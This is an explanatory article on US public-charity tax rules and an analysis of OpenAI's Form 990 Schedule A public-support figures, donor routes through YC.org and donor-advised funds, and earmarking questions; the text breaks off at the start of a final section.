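# OpenAI's public charity status and its Form 990 Schedule A filings

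## What makes a charity "publicly supported" under US tax law?

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI Inc., the nonprofit from which the developer of ChatGPT grew, in Delaware in 2015. It took the name OpenAI Foundation in 2025. It is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the Internal Revenue Code, which exempts charitable, scientific and educational organisations from federal income tax. Like most such charities, it files a public return, Form 990, with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) every year. On Schedule A of that return, a charity has to state why it is not a private foundation, and OpenAI's stated reason is that it has broad public support. That claim is not obviously right, because a few very large donors, Musk the best known of them, supplied most of its early money. Whether it holds depends on a calculation with some odd features.

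### Private foundation as the default

The U.S. Code's *Internal Revenue Code § 509* defines a private foundation as any 501(c)(3) organisation "other than" the four kinds listed in section 509(a). Under the U.S. Code's *Internal Revenue Code § 508* (2023), the IRS presumes that an organisation is a private foundation unless it notifies the IRS otherwise, though churches and some very small charities do not have to give notice. Tax lawyers call any 501(c)(3) organisation that is not a private foundation a public charity.

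The first exception, section 509(a)(1), refers to a list in section 170(b)(1)(A), the part of the code on donors' deductions. Churches, schools and hospitals are on that list because of what they do. Clause (vi) covers organisations based on their funding, if they normally receive a substantial part of their support from government or the general public. OpenAI claims this exception on Schedule A of its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2024), where it is line 7 of twelve possible reasons that an organisation "is not a private foundation".

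For a founder who is also a donor, the difference between a public charity and a private foundation is mostly tax. According to the IRS's *Publication 526 (2025), Charitable Contributions*, a person can deduct cash gifts to a public charity up to 60 percent of adjusted gross income, compared with 30 percent for most private foundations. For property that has risen in value, the limits are usually 30 and 20 percent. A public charity is also exempt from the 1.39 percent tax on net investment income in the U.S. Code's *Excise tax based on investment income*, and from the private foundation rules on payout, self-dealing and business holdings.

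### From gifts to a percentage

The test compares a charity's public support with its total support over the current tax year and the previous four. The Treasury Department set out the rules in a regulation, *26 CFR § 1.170A–9* (2014), and the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule A (Form 990)* (2025) cover the same rules line by line. A charity that claims public charity status on the same basis as OpenAI fills in Part II of the schedule.

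Line 1 is for gifts, grants and membership fees. The charity can value gifts of property by any reasonable method, and it leaves out donated services such as free advertising space. If it uses accrual accounting, it enters a grant payable over several years at its present value when it receives the commitment. Line 2 is for taxes that a government levies on the charity's behalf. Line 3 is for premises or services that a government provides free, and line 4 is the total of lines 1 through 3.

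Line 5 applies the 2 percent cap. The charity adds up what each donor gave over the five years and enters the part of each total that exceeds 2 percent of total support, known as excess contributions. Splitting a gift among family members does not avoid the cap, because the charity must treat a donor, the donor's spouse and certain other relatives as one person. Some people with business ties to the donor are also included. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions and special rules*, for example, the group includes anyone who owns more than 20 percent of the voting power of a company that is itself a substantial contributor.

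In the IRS's sample list of large donors, the cap is $12,000. An "XYZ Foundation" on the list gave $80,000 over five years, so $68,000 of that is excess, and the six donors' excess contributions total $127,000. Charities keep such a list in their own records. The IRS warns them not to file it with the return because the public may be able to inspect it, so people who read Schedule A see the total excess on line 5 but no donor names.

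Public support (line 6) is line 4 minus line 5. Total support (line 11) is the full amount on line 4 plus interest, dividends, rents and royalties (line 8), net income from unrelated business (line 9) and any other support (line 10). The public support percentage (line 14) is line 6 divided by line 11. The cap on line 5 is a share of line 11, so the preparer has to work out total support first.

In symbols, let T be total support, C the contributions on line 4, and gᵢ the five-year total from each donor who is subject to the cap. Then:

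public support percentage = 100 × [C − Σ max(0, gᵢ − 0.02T)] ÷ T

A very large gift therefore counts in full toward the denominator, but counts toward the numerator only up to 2 percent of the denominator. A charity funded entirely by unrelated donors above the cap would need 17 of them to reach one third. If it also had small donors, each additional dollar from a donor already over the cap would lower its percentage.

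Some money stays out of the fraction altogether. Congress excluded capital gains from its definition of support, so a charity that sells shares at a large profit adds nothing to its total support by doing so, although dividends on the same shares would have counted. Income from the charity's own charitable work, such as an orchestra's ticket sales, goes on line 12 and enters neither half of the fraction. (A charity that gets almost all its support this way, and very little from government or the public, cannot use the clause (vi) route at all.)

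A charity may also leave an "unusual grant" out of the public support calculation. This is generally a substantial gift that a disinterested party makes because the charity is publicly supported, in an amount that is unexpected and large enough to endanger the charity's status if counted. The charity must list each grant's amount, without the giver's name, in Part VI of the schedule. It can ask the IRS for a ruling before accepting the money.

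### Money that escapes the cap

The cap applies to contributions from individuals, trusts, corporations and private foundations. It does not normally apply to contributions from governments or from other charities publicly supported under clause (vi). Treasury reasons that such a charity has already collected its money from the public, so its grants are "indirect contributions from the general public".

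The exception can determine whether a charity passes. In the first worked example in the Code of Federal Regulations, a charity has total support of $600,000, which makes the cap $12,000. Six large donors gave a total of $170,000, of which $72,000 counts. The United Fund, a publicly supported fundraising body, gave $40,000, and all of it counts even though it is more than three times the cap. With $40,000 from a city and $50,000 from smaller donors, public support comes to $202,000, or 33.67 percent, and the charity just passes. If the cap had applied to the United Fund, the figure would have been 29 percent.

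Donor-advised funds extend the exception beyond bodies like the United Fund. Treasury described these funds in the Federal Register (2023) as accounts at a charity, where donors contribute money and then give nonbinding advice about grants and investments. The charity that runs the account is its sponsor. Under the statutory definition, quoted in a 2017 IRS notice, the sponsor owns and controls the account and the donor has only "advisory privileges". A grant from a donor-advised fund is therefore legally a grant from the sponsor. If the sponsor is a publicly supported charity, as it normally is, the recipient counts the whole grant as public support, unless the original donor expressly or impliedly earmarked the money for that recipient.

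As the law firm Adler & Colvin (2017) explained, Charity B is a private foundation if Donor A supplies all its funding directly, but a public charity if Donor A asks a donor-advised fund to supply the same funding. In the 2017 notice, the IRS proposed to close this gap by treating the person behind the fund as the direct donor, though only for the public support calculation. Its instructions for 2025 contain no such step, and still exempt gifts from publicly supported charities without singling out donor-advised funds.

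### An invented charity with $100 million

Suppose a charity has total support of $100 million over five years, which makes the cap $2 million. One individual gives $40 million, and the sponsor of a donor-advised fund gives $30 million. Many small donors, all well below the cap, together give $20 million. The charity's investments earn $10 million in interest and dividends.

| Source | Total support | Public support under the rules | Public support if the $30m were one person's gift |
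|---|---|---|---|
| One individual | $40m | $2m | $2m |
| Sponsor of a donor-advised fund | $30m | $30m | $2m |
| Many small donors | $20m | $20m | $20m |
| Investment income | $10m | $0 | $0 |
| Total | $100m | $52m | $24m |

On the form, line 4 is $90 million. Line 5 is $38 million, the part of the individual's gift above the cap. That leaves $52 million on line 6, and dividing by $100 million gives 52 percent.

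In the last column, the $30 million counts as a gift from the person behind the fund, who is unrelated to the first donor. Excess contributions rise to $66 million and the percentage drops to 24, although the charity has received the same amount of money. If that person had also given the $40 million, the two gifts would share a single $2 million allowance, and the percentage would be 22.

### Below a third

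With 52 percent public support, the charity passes the main test, which requires at least one third of total support to come from the public, and it doesn't need to meet any further test. With 24 percent, it fails the main test but can still try to qualify under the facts-and-circumstances test.

The fallback test has two fixed requirements. Public support must be at least 10 percent of total support, and the charity must organise itself to attract new public or government money continuously, for instance through a genuine fundraising programme of reasonable scope for its work. Treasury allows a charity in its early years to limit its appeals to the people most likely to provide seed money.

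If a charity meets those two requirements, the IRS then weighs several other factors. The further the charity's public support is above 10 percent, the less it has to prove on the rest. It helps if the money comes from a representative number of people rather than one family, though Treasury's regulation makes allowances for charities in fields that appeal to only a few. It also helps if the board represents the broad interests of the public, for example by including public officials, community leaders and experts in the charity's field. Services open to the public count in the charity's favour. A research institution can also cite regular publication of scholarly studies that universities or the public widely use, and a membership body can cite affordable dues and wide recruitment. The charity does not have to satisfy every factor, but it must explain its case in Part VI of Schedule A.

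Treasury's examples show roughly where the line falls. A hypothetical orchestra has $520,000 of countable support, including $200,000 from each of two unrelated donors. Its public support is 27 percent, nearly all of it from a $120,000 local Community Chest grant that is exempt from the cap. It passes because of its concerts, a new fundraising campaign and a board that includes a college teacher, a banker and a doctor. A family trust with 17 percent fails because the founder and two relatives are the only trustees and its only fundraising is an annual ball at the founder's house. A public garden with many visitors and an independent board also fails because its public support is only 5 percent, and other factors are not considered below 10 percent.

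So a charity like the one in the 24 percent column might or might not count as publicly supported, depending on its board, its fundraising and what it does for the public.

### New charities and the two-year rule

A new charity has no five-year record, so it does not have to meet the percentages during its first five tax years as a 501(c)(3) organisation. It qualifies if its structure, programmes and fundraising plans show that it can reasonably be expected to meet one of the two tests. Treasury adopted this rule and the five-year measuring period in final regulations published in the Federal Register (2011). For those years the charity ticks a box on line 13 of Schedule A and does not report a public support percentage, though the IRS advises it to calculate the percentage privately.

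The sixth year is the first in which a charity's status depends on the support it has received. For that year, it can qualify on its support in either years two to six or years one to five.

After that, a charity that passes in one year counts as publicly supported for that year and the next. On Schedule A, a charity checks line 16a if its public support reaches a third over the current five years, or line 16b if it falls short now but reached a third on the previous year's form. Lines 17a and 17b work the same way for the facts-and-circumstances test. An established charity therefore loses its status only if it fails both tests two years running, which gives it a year's warning. Because the test covers five years, an enormous gift affects the percentage on five returns and then drops out of the calculation.

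A charity that fails the public support test two years in a row becomes a private foundation from the first day of the second year, at first for limited purposes. It must switch to Form 990-PF and becomes liable for the tax on investment income. From the following year, the IRS treats it as a private foundation for all purposes.

Donors can generally rely on the IRS's letter recognising a public charity until the IRS publishes notice that the charity's status has changed. A donor cannot rely on the letter if they were responsible for, or knew of, whatever caused the charity to lose its status. An ordinary donor can guard against this by getting a signed statement from the charity, with five years of financial data, that the gift will not cause it to lose public charity status. Treasury did not extend this protection to a charity's founders or managers, but the charity can ask the IRS for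 a ruling before accepting a gift from one of them.

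## What has OpenAI reported on Schedule A?

OpenAI applied to the IRS for tax exemption in September 2016, and the IRS granted it in a letter dated 3 November 2016. When a charity applies this promptly, the IRS normally backdates the exemption to the charity's formation, which makes 2015 OpenAI's first tax year, even though it was a short one. A new charity's public support percentages don't affect its public charity status until its sixth tax year, which for OpenAI was 2020.

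Text copies of OpenAI's returns don't show which box it ticked in Part I of Schedule A as the basis for its public charity status, but the part it filled in next suggests line 7, broad public support. The returns for 2020, 2022, 2023 and 2024 all have figures in Part II and none in Part III. Part II is for charities that tick line 5, 7 or 8. Line 5 covers bodies that support a state university and line 8 covers community trusts, so only line 7 fits OpenAI.

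### Contributions and percentages since 2016

*Openai Inc*, a page in ProPublica's database of nonprofit tax returns, lists the yearly contributions below. The other columns cover the five years ending in the year shown. Amounts marked "about" are calculated from the reported percentage and the yearly figures on later returns, assuming OpenAI received nothing in 2015.

| Tax year | Contributions that year | Total support, five years | 2 percent cap | Excess contributions (line 5) | Public support percentage |
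|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.78m | – | – | – | not required |
| 2017 | $33.23m | – | – | – | not required |
| 2018 | $49.92m | – | – | – | not required |
| 2019 | $33.58m | about $130.58m | about $2.61m | about $41.21m | 68.39 |
| 2020 | $2.66m | $133.34m | $2.67m | $41.04m | 69.10 |
| 2021 | $3,066 | about $119.57m | about $2.39m | about $38.09m | 68.00 |
| 2022 | $1,611 | $86.38m | $1.73m | $39.83m | 53.64 |
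| 2023 | $5.02m | $41.78m | $0.84m | $0 | 98.78 |
| 2024 | $4,433 | $8.87m | $0.18m | $0 | 86.75 |

OpenAI received $130.5 million in its first four full years and only $7.7 million in the next five. By 2020 it was pursuing its research through OpenAI LP, which OpenAI's 2020 return describes as a capped-profit company for increasing investment in computing and staff. The nonprofit controlled that company but no longer needed large donations to pay for the research.

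The 68.39 percent for 2019 comes from line 15 of the 2020 return, where a charity repeats the previous year's percentage. OpenAI did not need to calculate a percentage for 2019 because that was at most its fifth tax year. Its accountants either put one on the 2019 return anyway or calculated it afterwards for comparison.

Every percentage in the table is well above one third, so OpenAI has not had to rely on the facts-and-circumstances test.

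### The 2020 return, line by line

The 2020 return covers 2016 to 2020. OpenAI reported contributions of $133,172,450 over those years (line 4), plus $96,787 in interest and similar income (line 8) and $70,522 in other income (line 10). Total support was therefore $133,339,759 (line 11). The 2 percent cap was $2,666,795.

On line 5, OpenAI entered excess contributions of $41,040,826. Subtracting them from the contributions leaves public support of $92,131,624 (line 6). The percentage on line 14 is then:

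92,131,624 ÷ 133,339,759 = 69.10 percent

This was a comfortable pass. OpenAI could have had another $47.7 million in excess contributions and still reached one third.

The change in line 5 from 2019 to 2020 suggests that three donors were over the cap. The cap rose by about $55,000, so any donor who was over it and gave nothing in 2020 would have had about $55,000 less in excess contributions. The total on line 5 fell by about $165,000, three times as much. Three donors would also produce the reported 2019 percentage of 68.39, whereas two would produce 68.43 and four would produce 68.35. This inference would fail if one of the large donors had given again in 2020 or if OpenAI had received money in 2015.

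If three donors exceeded the cap, they gave a combined $49.0 million over the five years, made up of $41.0 million in excess contributions and three allowances of $2.67 million each. The remaining $84.1 million counted in full, so it must have come from sources exempt from the cap, donors who each gave less than $2.67 million, or both. If none of it came from exempt sources, there must have been at least 32 such donors.

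### Why the percentage fell in 2022

OpenAI's 2022 return covers 2018 to 2022, so it no longer includes the $47.0 million in contributions from 2016 and 2017. Line 5, the amount excluded from public support, was only $1.2 million lower than on the 2020 return, so nearly all of that $47.0 million had counted as public support.

Line 5 barely moved partly because the cap also fell, from $2.67 million to $1.73 million, which added to each large donor's excess. If the same three donors account for line 5 on both returns, they gave about $4.0 million in 2016 and 2017 and about $45.0 million after that. OpenAI's early money would then have looked much more "public", in the tax sense, than its money from 2018 onward. Public support fell by half, to $46.3 million, while total support fell by only about a third, so the public support percentage dropped to 53.64%.

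### From $39.8 million to zero

On OpenAI's 2023 return, line 5 was zero. That return covered 2019 to 2023, so it dropped only 2018, OpenAI's best year for donations, from the previous return's period. The public support percentage jumped to 98.78%, and about $508,000 in investment and other income was the only part of total support that did not count as public support.

For both returns to be right, the large donors must have given nearly all their money in 2018. The zero means that no donor subject to the cap gave more than $835,545 from 2019 to 2023. A donor with excess contributions on the 2022 return, however, had given more than $1,727,653 from 2018 to 2022. The difference, $892,108, must have come in 2018, as must all of that donor's excess. So the 2018 gifts from such donors were at least:

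$39,825,320 + $892,108 × the number of donors over the cap

If there was one donor, the minimum is about $40.7 million, or 82 percent of everything OpenAI received in 2018. If there were three, it is $42.5 million. There cannot have been more than 11, because the minimum would then exceed OpenAI's total contributions for the year.

The zero also means that all of the $33.58 million OpenAI received in 2019 counted as public support. If none of it came from exempt sources, at least 41 donors must have contributed. That seems unlikely for a total of exactly $33,580,000, which looks more like a few large gifts in round numbers. More likely, most of the 2019 money came through exempt public charities. In that case, OpenAI went from a year when most of its money came from donors subject to the cap to a year when almost none did. This could happen if a donor switched from giving directly to giving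 through a donor-advised fund.

The other possibility is that OpenAI's accountants calculated line 5 incorrectly. The returns do contain smaller oddities. ProPublica lists rental income of $1 million in 2019 and $515,000 in 2020, but neither amount appears on line 8, where rent normally belongs. The 2020 contributions also include $51,337 in donated computing services, although charities are supposed to leave out donated services. These amounts make little difference. Adding the missing rent, including $22,393 from 2016, would lower the 2020 percentage to about 68.4 and the 2024 percentage to about 82.

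Some evidence suggests that line 5 was not a mistake. The same accounting firm prepared the 2020, 2022, 2023 and 2024 returns, and the last three carry the same individual preparer's number. Someone who entered $39.8 million on that line one year presumably knew the next year that it needed a calculation. Schedule B, which lists major donors, might show whether there was a mistake, but the public copies of the 2020 and 2023 returns have "RESTRICTED" in place of the details.

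Even a large mistake might not have changed the result for 2023. Assuming the 2020 and 2023 contributions counted in full, OpenAI's public support would have fallen below one third only if more than about $28 million of the 2019 money had come from donors over the cap.

The copy of the 2023 return hosted by the news site The Conversation has the wrong years in Part II. The columns are headed 2018 to 2022, but the amounts are for 2019 to 2023. The $33.58 million for 2019 therefore appears under 2018, which makes 2018 look like part of the five-year period. Schedules C and D in the same copy are also marked 2022, so the error probably comes from the software that produced it.

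### How much depends on the 2024 zero

On its 2024 return, OpenAI reported total support of only $8,868,826 for the five years from 2020 to 2024. Most of it came from contributions of $2.66 million in 2020 and $5.02 million in 2023. Contributions in the other three years came to $9,110. The rest was investment income, which is the only reason the public support percentage was 86.75% rather than 100%.

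The cap was now only $177,377. If no donor exceeded it, and no money came from exempt sources, OpenAI needed at least 44 donors to reach its total. The percentage is therefore very sensitive to who gave the money in 2020 and 2023, as this comparison shows:

| Assumed source of the money | Public support | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| As reported, with no excess contributions | $7.69m | 86.75 |
| 2020 money from one capped donor, 2023 money counts in full | $5.21m | 58.7 |
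| 2023 money from one capped donor, 2020 money counts in full | $2.85m | 32.1 |
| One capped donor in each year, unrelated to each other | $0.36m | 4.1 |

The result depends most on who made the 2023 contributions. If they came from a single individual, company or private foundation, OpenAI would have fallen just over a percentage point short of the one-third threshold and would have needed the facts-and-circumstances test to pass on its 2024 figures. If the 2020 contributions also came from a single such donor, OpenAI could not have met even that test.

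Neither case would have made OpenAI a private foundation in 2024, because passing the public support test in 2023 would have preserved its status for the following year. The 2023 result is also much less sensitive to that year's contributions. Treating them all as one capped donor's gift lowers the 2023 percentage only to about 89%. OpenAI would have lost its status in 2024 only if line 5 had been badly wrong on both returns and most of the 2019 money had also come from capped donors.

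### The 2025 return

OpenAI has filed a tax return with figures for the end of 2025. 金融界's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构，截至2025年底资产价值约1670亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes it as a new filing obtained by the New York Times and puts the foundation's holdings at about $167 billion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) divides that into $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. The New York Times story, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), is dated 1 December 2026. That timing is consistent with OpenAI's 2020, 2023 and 2024 returns, each signed in mid-November of the following year.

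It is not yet confirmed whether OpenAI's 2025 return is a Form 990 with a Schedule A or a Form 990-PF, the return for private foundations. Kindora, a database for charities seeking grants, gives "IRS Form 990-PF, fiscal year 2025" as the source for its OpenAI page, but the data on that page come from another source. Its totals of $691,000 in revenue, $7.8 million in expenses and $14.7 million in assets match OpenAI's Form 990 for 2024. All 22 grants that Kindora dates to 2025 are also on the 2024 return, including $133,000 for Washington University in St. Louis. OpenAI's actual 2025 return would show assets more than 10,000 times as large, so Kindora's label is no evidence that OpenAI has become a private foundation.

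The two-year rule also makes it unlikely that OpenAI will have to file Form 990-PF, the private foundation return, for 2025. If its reported 86.75 percent for 2024 is correct, OpenAI remains a publicly supported charity throughout 2025, whatever it received that year. It would have to file the form only if it had failed the public support test in both 2024 and 2025, which would contradict its 2024 return, or if it had lost or given up its status in some other way. The 2024 result does not count for 2026, when OpenAI will need to pass on either its 2025 or its 2026 figures.

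## How could a charity with a few very large donors pass?

OpenAI's public returns do not name its donors, but many of the names have come out through the returns of charities that gave it money, press investigations and a lawsuit that Musk brought against it. Much of the early money reached OpenAI through other public charities, whose grants are normally exempt from the 2 percent cap, no matter how few people supplied the money.

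### The known donors

The usual source for OpenAI's early donors is an investigation that the technology news site TechCrunch published in May 2023. As The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, reported, it could trace only about $15 million to Musk, who had claimed to have given $100 million and then lowered that to around $50 million. These are the main amounts on TechCrunch's list:

| Source of the money | Amount | Does the cap apply? |
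|---|---|---|
| YC.org, 2016 | $10.0m | Not unless earmarked |
| YC.org, 2017 | $16.0m | Not unless earmarked |
| Sam Altman, forgiven loan | $3.78m | Yes |
| Open Philanthropy, three gifts | $30m | Depends on which body paid |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $30m | Not unless earmarked |
| Fidelity Charitable | $7.8m | Not unless earmarked |

The foundation of Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, also gave.

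Tax filings support the first three rows. YC.org's 2016 return lists a $10,000,000 grant to OpenAI, and its amended 2017 return lists another $16,028,500. Both returns are on Siviq, a website that republishes IRS data. OpenAI received $13,784,637 in 2016. Subtracting YC.org's grant leaves $3,784,637, which matches Altman's forgiven loan. ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* reports that OpenAI's application for tax exemption listed a $10 million loan from Altman, so he seems to have forgiven only part of the loan.

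The other three rows are based on TechCrunch's reporting, and they may overlap. Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker that recommends gifts for other organizations to pay. If some of the gifts it recommended came from a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, the table counts that money twice.

### Musk's $38 million

The lawsuit produced a better figure for Musk's donations. The *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* of 15 January 2026, published by FindLaw, puts them at about $38 million. He gave $5 million a quarter for part of 2016 and 2017, and $12.7 million for office rent between September 2016 and September 2020. The total is consistent with OpenAI's statement that it raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

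Musk gave the $38 million to OpenAI indirectly, first through YC.org and later through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. The case went to trial in April 2026, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims after an advisory jury found that he had sued too late, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v. Altman et al*.

The rent payments help explain the zero on line 5 of OpenAI's 2023 return. If Musk paid at an even rate, he gave about $3.2 million in 2019 and $2.4 million in 2020. Either amount, given directly, would have been well over that return's cap of $835,545, but because the money came through donor-advised funds, it could count in full as public support. It may also have been most of the $2.66 million that OpenAI received in 2020.

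Whether money came directly or through public charities made an even bigger difference on the 2020 return, where the cap was $2.67 million. If Musk had given OpenAI $38 million directly, only $2.67 million would have counted as public support, but all of it would have counted if he had sent it through public charities without earmarking it.

### What was YC.org?

YC.org was a small grantmaking charity connected to Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman then ran. Altman was also YC.org's chief executive, and the charity had no paid staff. Like OpenAI, it claimed to be a publicly supported charity under clause (vi), so its grants could be exempt from the cap.

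It never had to prove that it qualified for that class, because on both returns it ticked the box for charities in their first five years. It took in $32.7 million over the two years and gave away nearly all of it, 80 percent to OpenAI and the rest to Y Combinator Research, a separate charity. By the end of 2017 it had $11,331 in cash. Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits, lists only short-form returns and electronic postcards for later years.

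YC.org reported only $837,460 in excess contributions on its own line 5, even though, according to TechCrunch, the Musk Foundation gave it $10 million in 2016. The Musk Foundation is a private foundation, so the cap should have applied, and that gift alone should have produced about $9.7 million in excess contributions. The $837,460 is exactly the excess that two other donors would have produced by giving a combined $1.5 million.

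On the amended 2017 return, which covers both years, the excess is $10,193,320. Two donors who gave a combined $11.5 million would produce exactly that figure, and one of them could well be the Musk Foundation, which gave $10 million. If so, YC.org left its largest donor off line 5 at first and corrected the omission later. YC.org could also have received the $10 million by a route that was exempt from the cap, but then the 2017 figure would need another explanation. Chris Clark, YC.org's treasurer, later signed OpenAI's 2020 return. That is a reason not to assume that a line 5 figure is correct, though it doesn't show that OpenAI made a similar mistake.

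If this was a mistake, correcting it would have made little difference to YC.org. With the Musk Foundation's gift capped, YC.org's public support for 2016 would still have been about 37 percent.

### Was the money earmarked?

The regulation that the IRS (2014) applies to public support limits the use of intermediaries. If a donor earmarks a gift to one charity for the benefit of another, the second charity must attribute the gift to the original donor and apply the cap, rather than treat the money as a grant from the first charity. The earmarking can be express or implied, so the rule can apply even without a written condition.

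The usual explanation for routing Musk's money through YC.org is that OpenAI did not yet have its tax exemption. YC.org acted as its fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that accepts deductible gifts for a project that is not yet exempt. This arrangement is common and lawful, but it is a weak defence against the claim that the money was earmarked for OpenAI. If Musk used YC.org only because OpenAI could not yet take the money, he meant it for OpenAI from the start.

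The court record also suggests that YC.org was unlikely to withhold Musk's money from OpenAI. According to FindLaw, Musk gave through YC.org on OpenAI's instruction, after YC.org assured him that it would "be able to grant funds to OpenAI via the sponsorship arrangement". Neither side identified an occasion when YC.org or a donor-advised fund had failed to pass his money on as directed. Altman also ran YC.org while he and Musk were co-chairs of OpenAI.

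OpenAI (2025) made the opposing case in court, though its purpose was to show that Musk had no right to sue over the donations. It argued that he had made no cash donations to OpenAI, because he had given the money to YC.org and the two fund sponsors, which then owned and controlled it. A proper fiscal sponsor has to choose the recipient independently of the donor, and OpenAI's lawyers cited IRS rulings to that effect. YC.org also had another grantee and held $5.5 million in cash at the end of 2016, so it did not simply forward each cheque on arrival.

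The judge rejected OpenAI's argument about Musk's right to sue, partly because Musk had advised the donations and the intermediaries had carried them out, but this was not a tax ruling. An intermediary's legal ownership of a gift also does not rule out earmarking, since an intermediary usually owns an earmarked gift for a while. Musk said he had attached conditions to his gifts, that OpenAI stay open source and remain a nonprofit. The judge left whether he had done so as a disputed question of fact.

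On this evidence, the $10 million from 2016 looks impliedly earmarked. The 2017 money is harder to judge. The pending exemption explains it less well, because OpenAI got its exemption in November 2016 and YC.org gave it another $16.0 million the following year. YC.org had only $5.5 million in cash when 2017 began, so at least $10.5 million of that grant came from money YC.org received after OpenAI could accept gifts directly. It is not publicly known who gave that money or why they still gave it through YC.org.

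OpenAI has a stronger case with the donor-advised funds. Musk's agreements with Vanguard and Fidelity made his gifts irrevocable and left him only the right to advise. Donors to such funds ordinarily give this kind of advice, and the IRS does not tell charities in its current instructions to treat it as earmarking. If it did count as earmarking, the cap would apply to nearly all grants from donor-advised funds.

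### The proposal to look through donor-advised funds

In Notice 2017-73, issued in December 2017, the IRS proposed attributing grants from donor-advised funds to the donors behind them. A charity would also have to treat all anonymous gifts as coming from one person. It could count a sponsor's grant without limit only if the sponsor stated that the money did not come from a donor-advised fund, or that no donor had advised the grant.

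Nine years later, this is still only a proposal. The notice asked for comments and did not change the rules. Treasury's 2023 proposed regulations on donor-advised funds dealt mainly with definitions and taxes on improper grants.

The proposal would have covered Musk's gifts through Vanguard and Fidelity, and any donor-advised gifts in the community foundation's $30 million. It would not have covered the YC.org money, because YC.org stated on its returns that it kept no donor-advised funds. Only the earmarking rule could apply to YC.org's grants.

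### Recalculating the 2020 result

OpenAI reported public support of 69.1 percent for 2016 to 2020. The table below shows what that figure would be if the cap applied to money from the intermediaries, assuming that OpenAI had counted all of this money in full and that each capped donor was unrelated to the donors already on line 5.

| Money treated as one donor's gift | Public support | Percentage |
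|---|---|---|
| None (as reported) | $92.1m | 69.1 |
| YC.org's $26.0m | $68.8m | 51.6 |
| Community foundation's $30m | $64.8m | 48.6 |
| YC.org's $26.0m and, separately, the community foundation's $30m | $41.4m | 31.1 |
| Musk's $38m, by all routes | $56.8m | 42.6 |
| Musk's $38m and, separately, the community foundation's $30m | $29.5m | 22.1 |

The rows for YC.org and Musk overlap, because some of the same money is in both.

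Musk's donations have attracted the most attention, but their earmarking alone could not have made OpenAI fail the public support test. A single donor would have had to give more than $50.3 million through exempt routes to bring the result below a third. Even the $50 million that Musk once mentioned would have left the result at 33.6 percent.

It also takes the community foundation's $30 million, and that part of the calculation is much weaker because a community foundation manages money for many donors. If two unrelated people had each given more than the cap toward the $30 million, the 31.1 percent would become 33.1 percent, still just short of passing. With three such donors, it would be 35.1 percent, and OpenAI would pass. There is also no public evidence that anyone earmarked this money, and without earmarking, the present rules let OpenAI count all of it.

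### Would OpenAI have passed with less than a third?

With 31.1 percent, or even 22.1, OpenAI would have been well above the 10 percent minimum for the facts-and-circumstances test.

OpenAI's best argument would have been its published research. Its 2020 return lists GPT-3, Jukebox (a network that generates music) and a collection of visualisations for other researchers, as well as a training programme for people from underrepresented groups. But by then the nonprofit was doing this work through a company it controlled, and only approved developers had access to GPT-3.

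The board helps OpenAI's case less. Only four of its eight voting members were independent, so it is a weak example of a board that represents the broad public. The small number of funding sources doesn't help either.

Fundraising would have been the biggest problem, because it is a fixed requirement. Efforts to win grants from other public charities count as fundraising. There is some evidence that OpenAI raised funds in its early years. In November 2017, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of OpenAI's other founders, presented Musk with strategies for raising more charitable money. In 2020, OpenAI reported no fundraising expenses and took in only $2.7 million. A charity can ask for money without spending any, but OpenAI would have had to explain in Part VI of Schedule A what it was doing to raise money.

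OpenAI could probably have defended a result of 31.1 percent on the basis of its research, provided it could show some continuing effort to raise money. At 22.1 percent, it would have had to prove more with the same limited record of fundraising.

### Open Philanthropy and line 5

Open Philanthropy's gifts provide a check on OpenAI's reported figures. Open Philanthropy's backers, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, have used both a private foundation, whose gifts are subject to the cap, and a donor-advised fund, whose grants normally are not. TechCrunch's list does not show which of the two paid OpenAI in each year, but only one answer each for 2018 and 2019 is consistent with line 5.

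If line 5 is right on both the 2022 and 2023 returns, donors over the cap must have given at least $40.7 million of the $49.9 million that OpenAI received in 2018, and everyone else at most $9.2 million. A $10 million gift from Open Philanthropy exceeds that $9.2 million, so it must have been subject to the cap, as a private foundation's gift would be.

By contrast, $10 million given in 2019 must have come through a public charity, because the zero on the 2023 return rules out a gift of that size that was subject to the cap.

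The reported figures are consistent if Open Philanthropy's money came from a private foundation in 2018 and a public charity in 2019. If both gifts came from the same kind of organization, at least one of the two returns has the wrong figure on line 5.

The 2018 limit also means that at most $9.2 million of the community foundation's $30 million can have arrived in 2018 and counted in full. If more arrived that year, OpenAI must already have applied the cap to some of it, and the 31.1 percent above would be too low because the calculation subtracts the same money twice.

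### Why outsiders cannot check

A private foundation has to publicly disclose the names of its large donors, while a public charity reports them to the IRS on Schedule B, whose public copy omits them. Because OpenAI files as a public charity, readers can't see the donor names that would help them check whether it qualifies as one.

Donors can sometimes be identified from the grants that charities and private foundations publish. That is how YC.org's $26.0 million came to light. But these records usually lead only to an intermediary. YC.org's own donor list reads "RESTRICTED", and the sponsor of a donor-advised fund names the charities it pays without saying which donor advised each grant. Individuals who give directly publish no such records. The routes Musk's donations took are known in detail only because he sued and both sides had to produce documents.

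Whether gifts were earmarked depends on what donors and intermediaries understood at the time of each gift, so even a full list of names would not settle the question. The IRS would need the letters and emails about each gift, as well as the donor list that OpenAI's accountants used for line 5.

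## Should OpenAI's nonprofit have been a private foundation, or be one now?

There are three arguments for calling OpenAI's nonprofit a private foundation. One is that it failed the public support test in its early years. Another is that its restructuring in October 2025 changed its classification. The most common is that it may pass the test but works like a private foundation without having to follow the rules for one.

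### The early years

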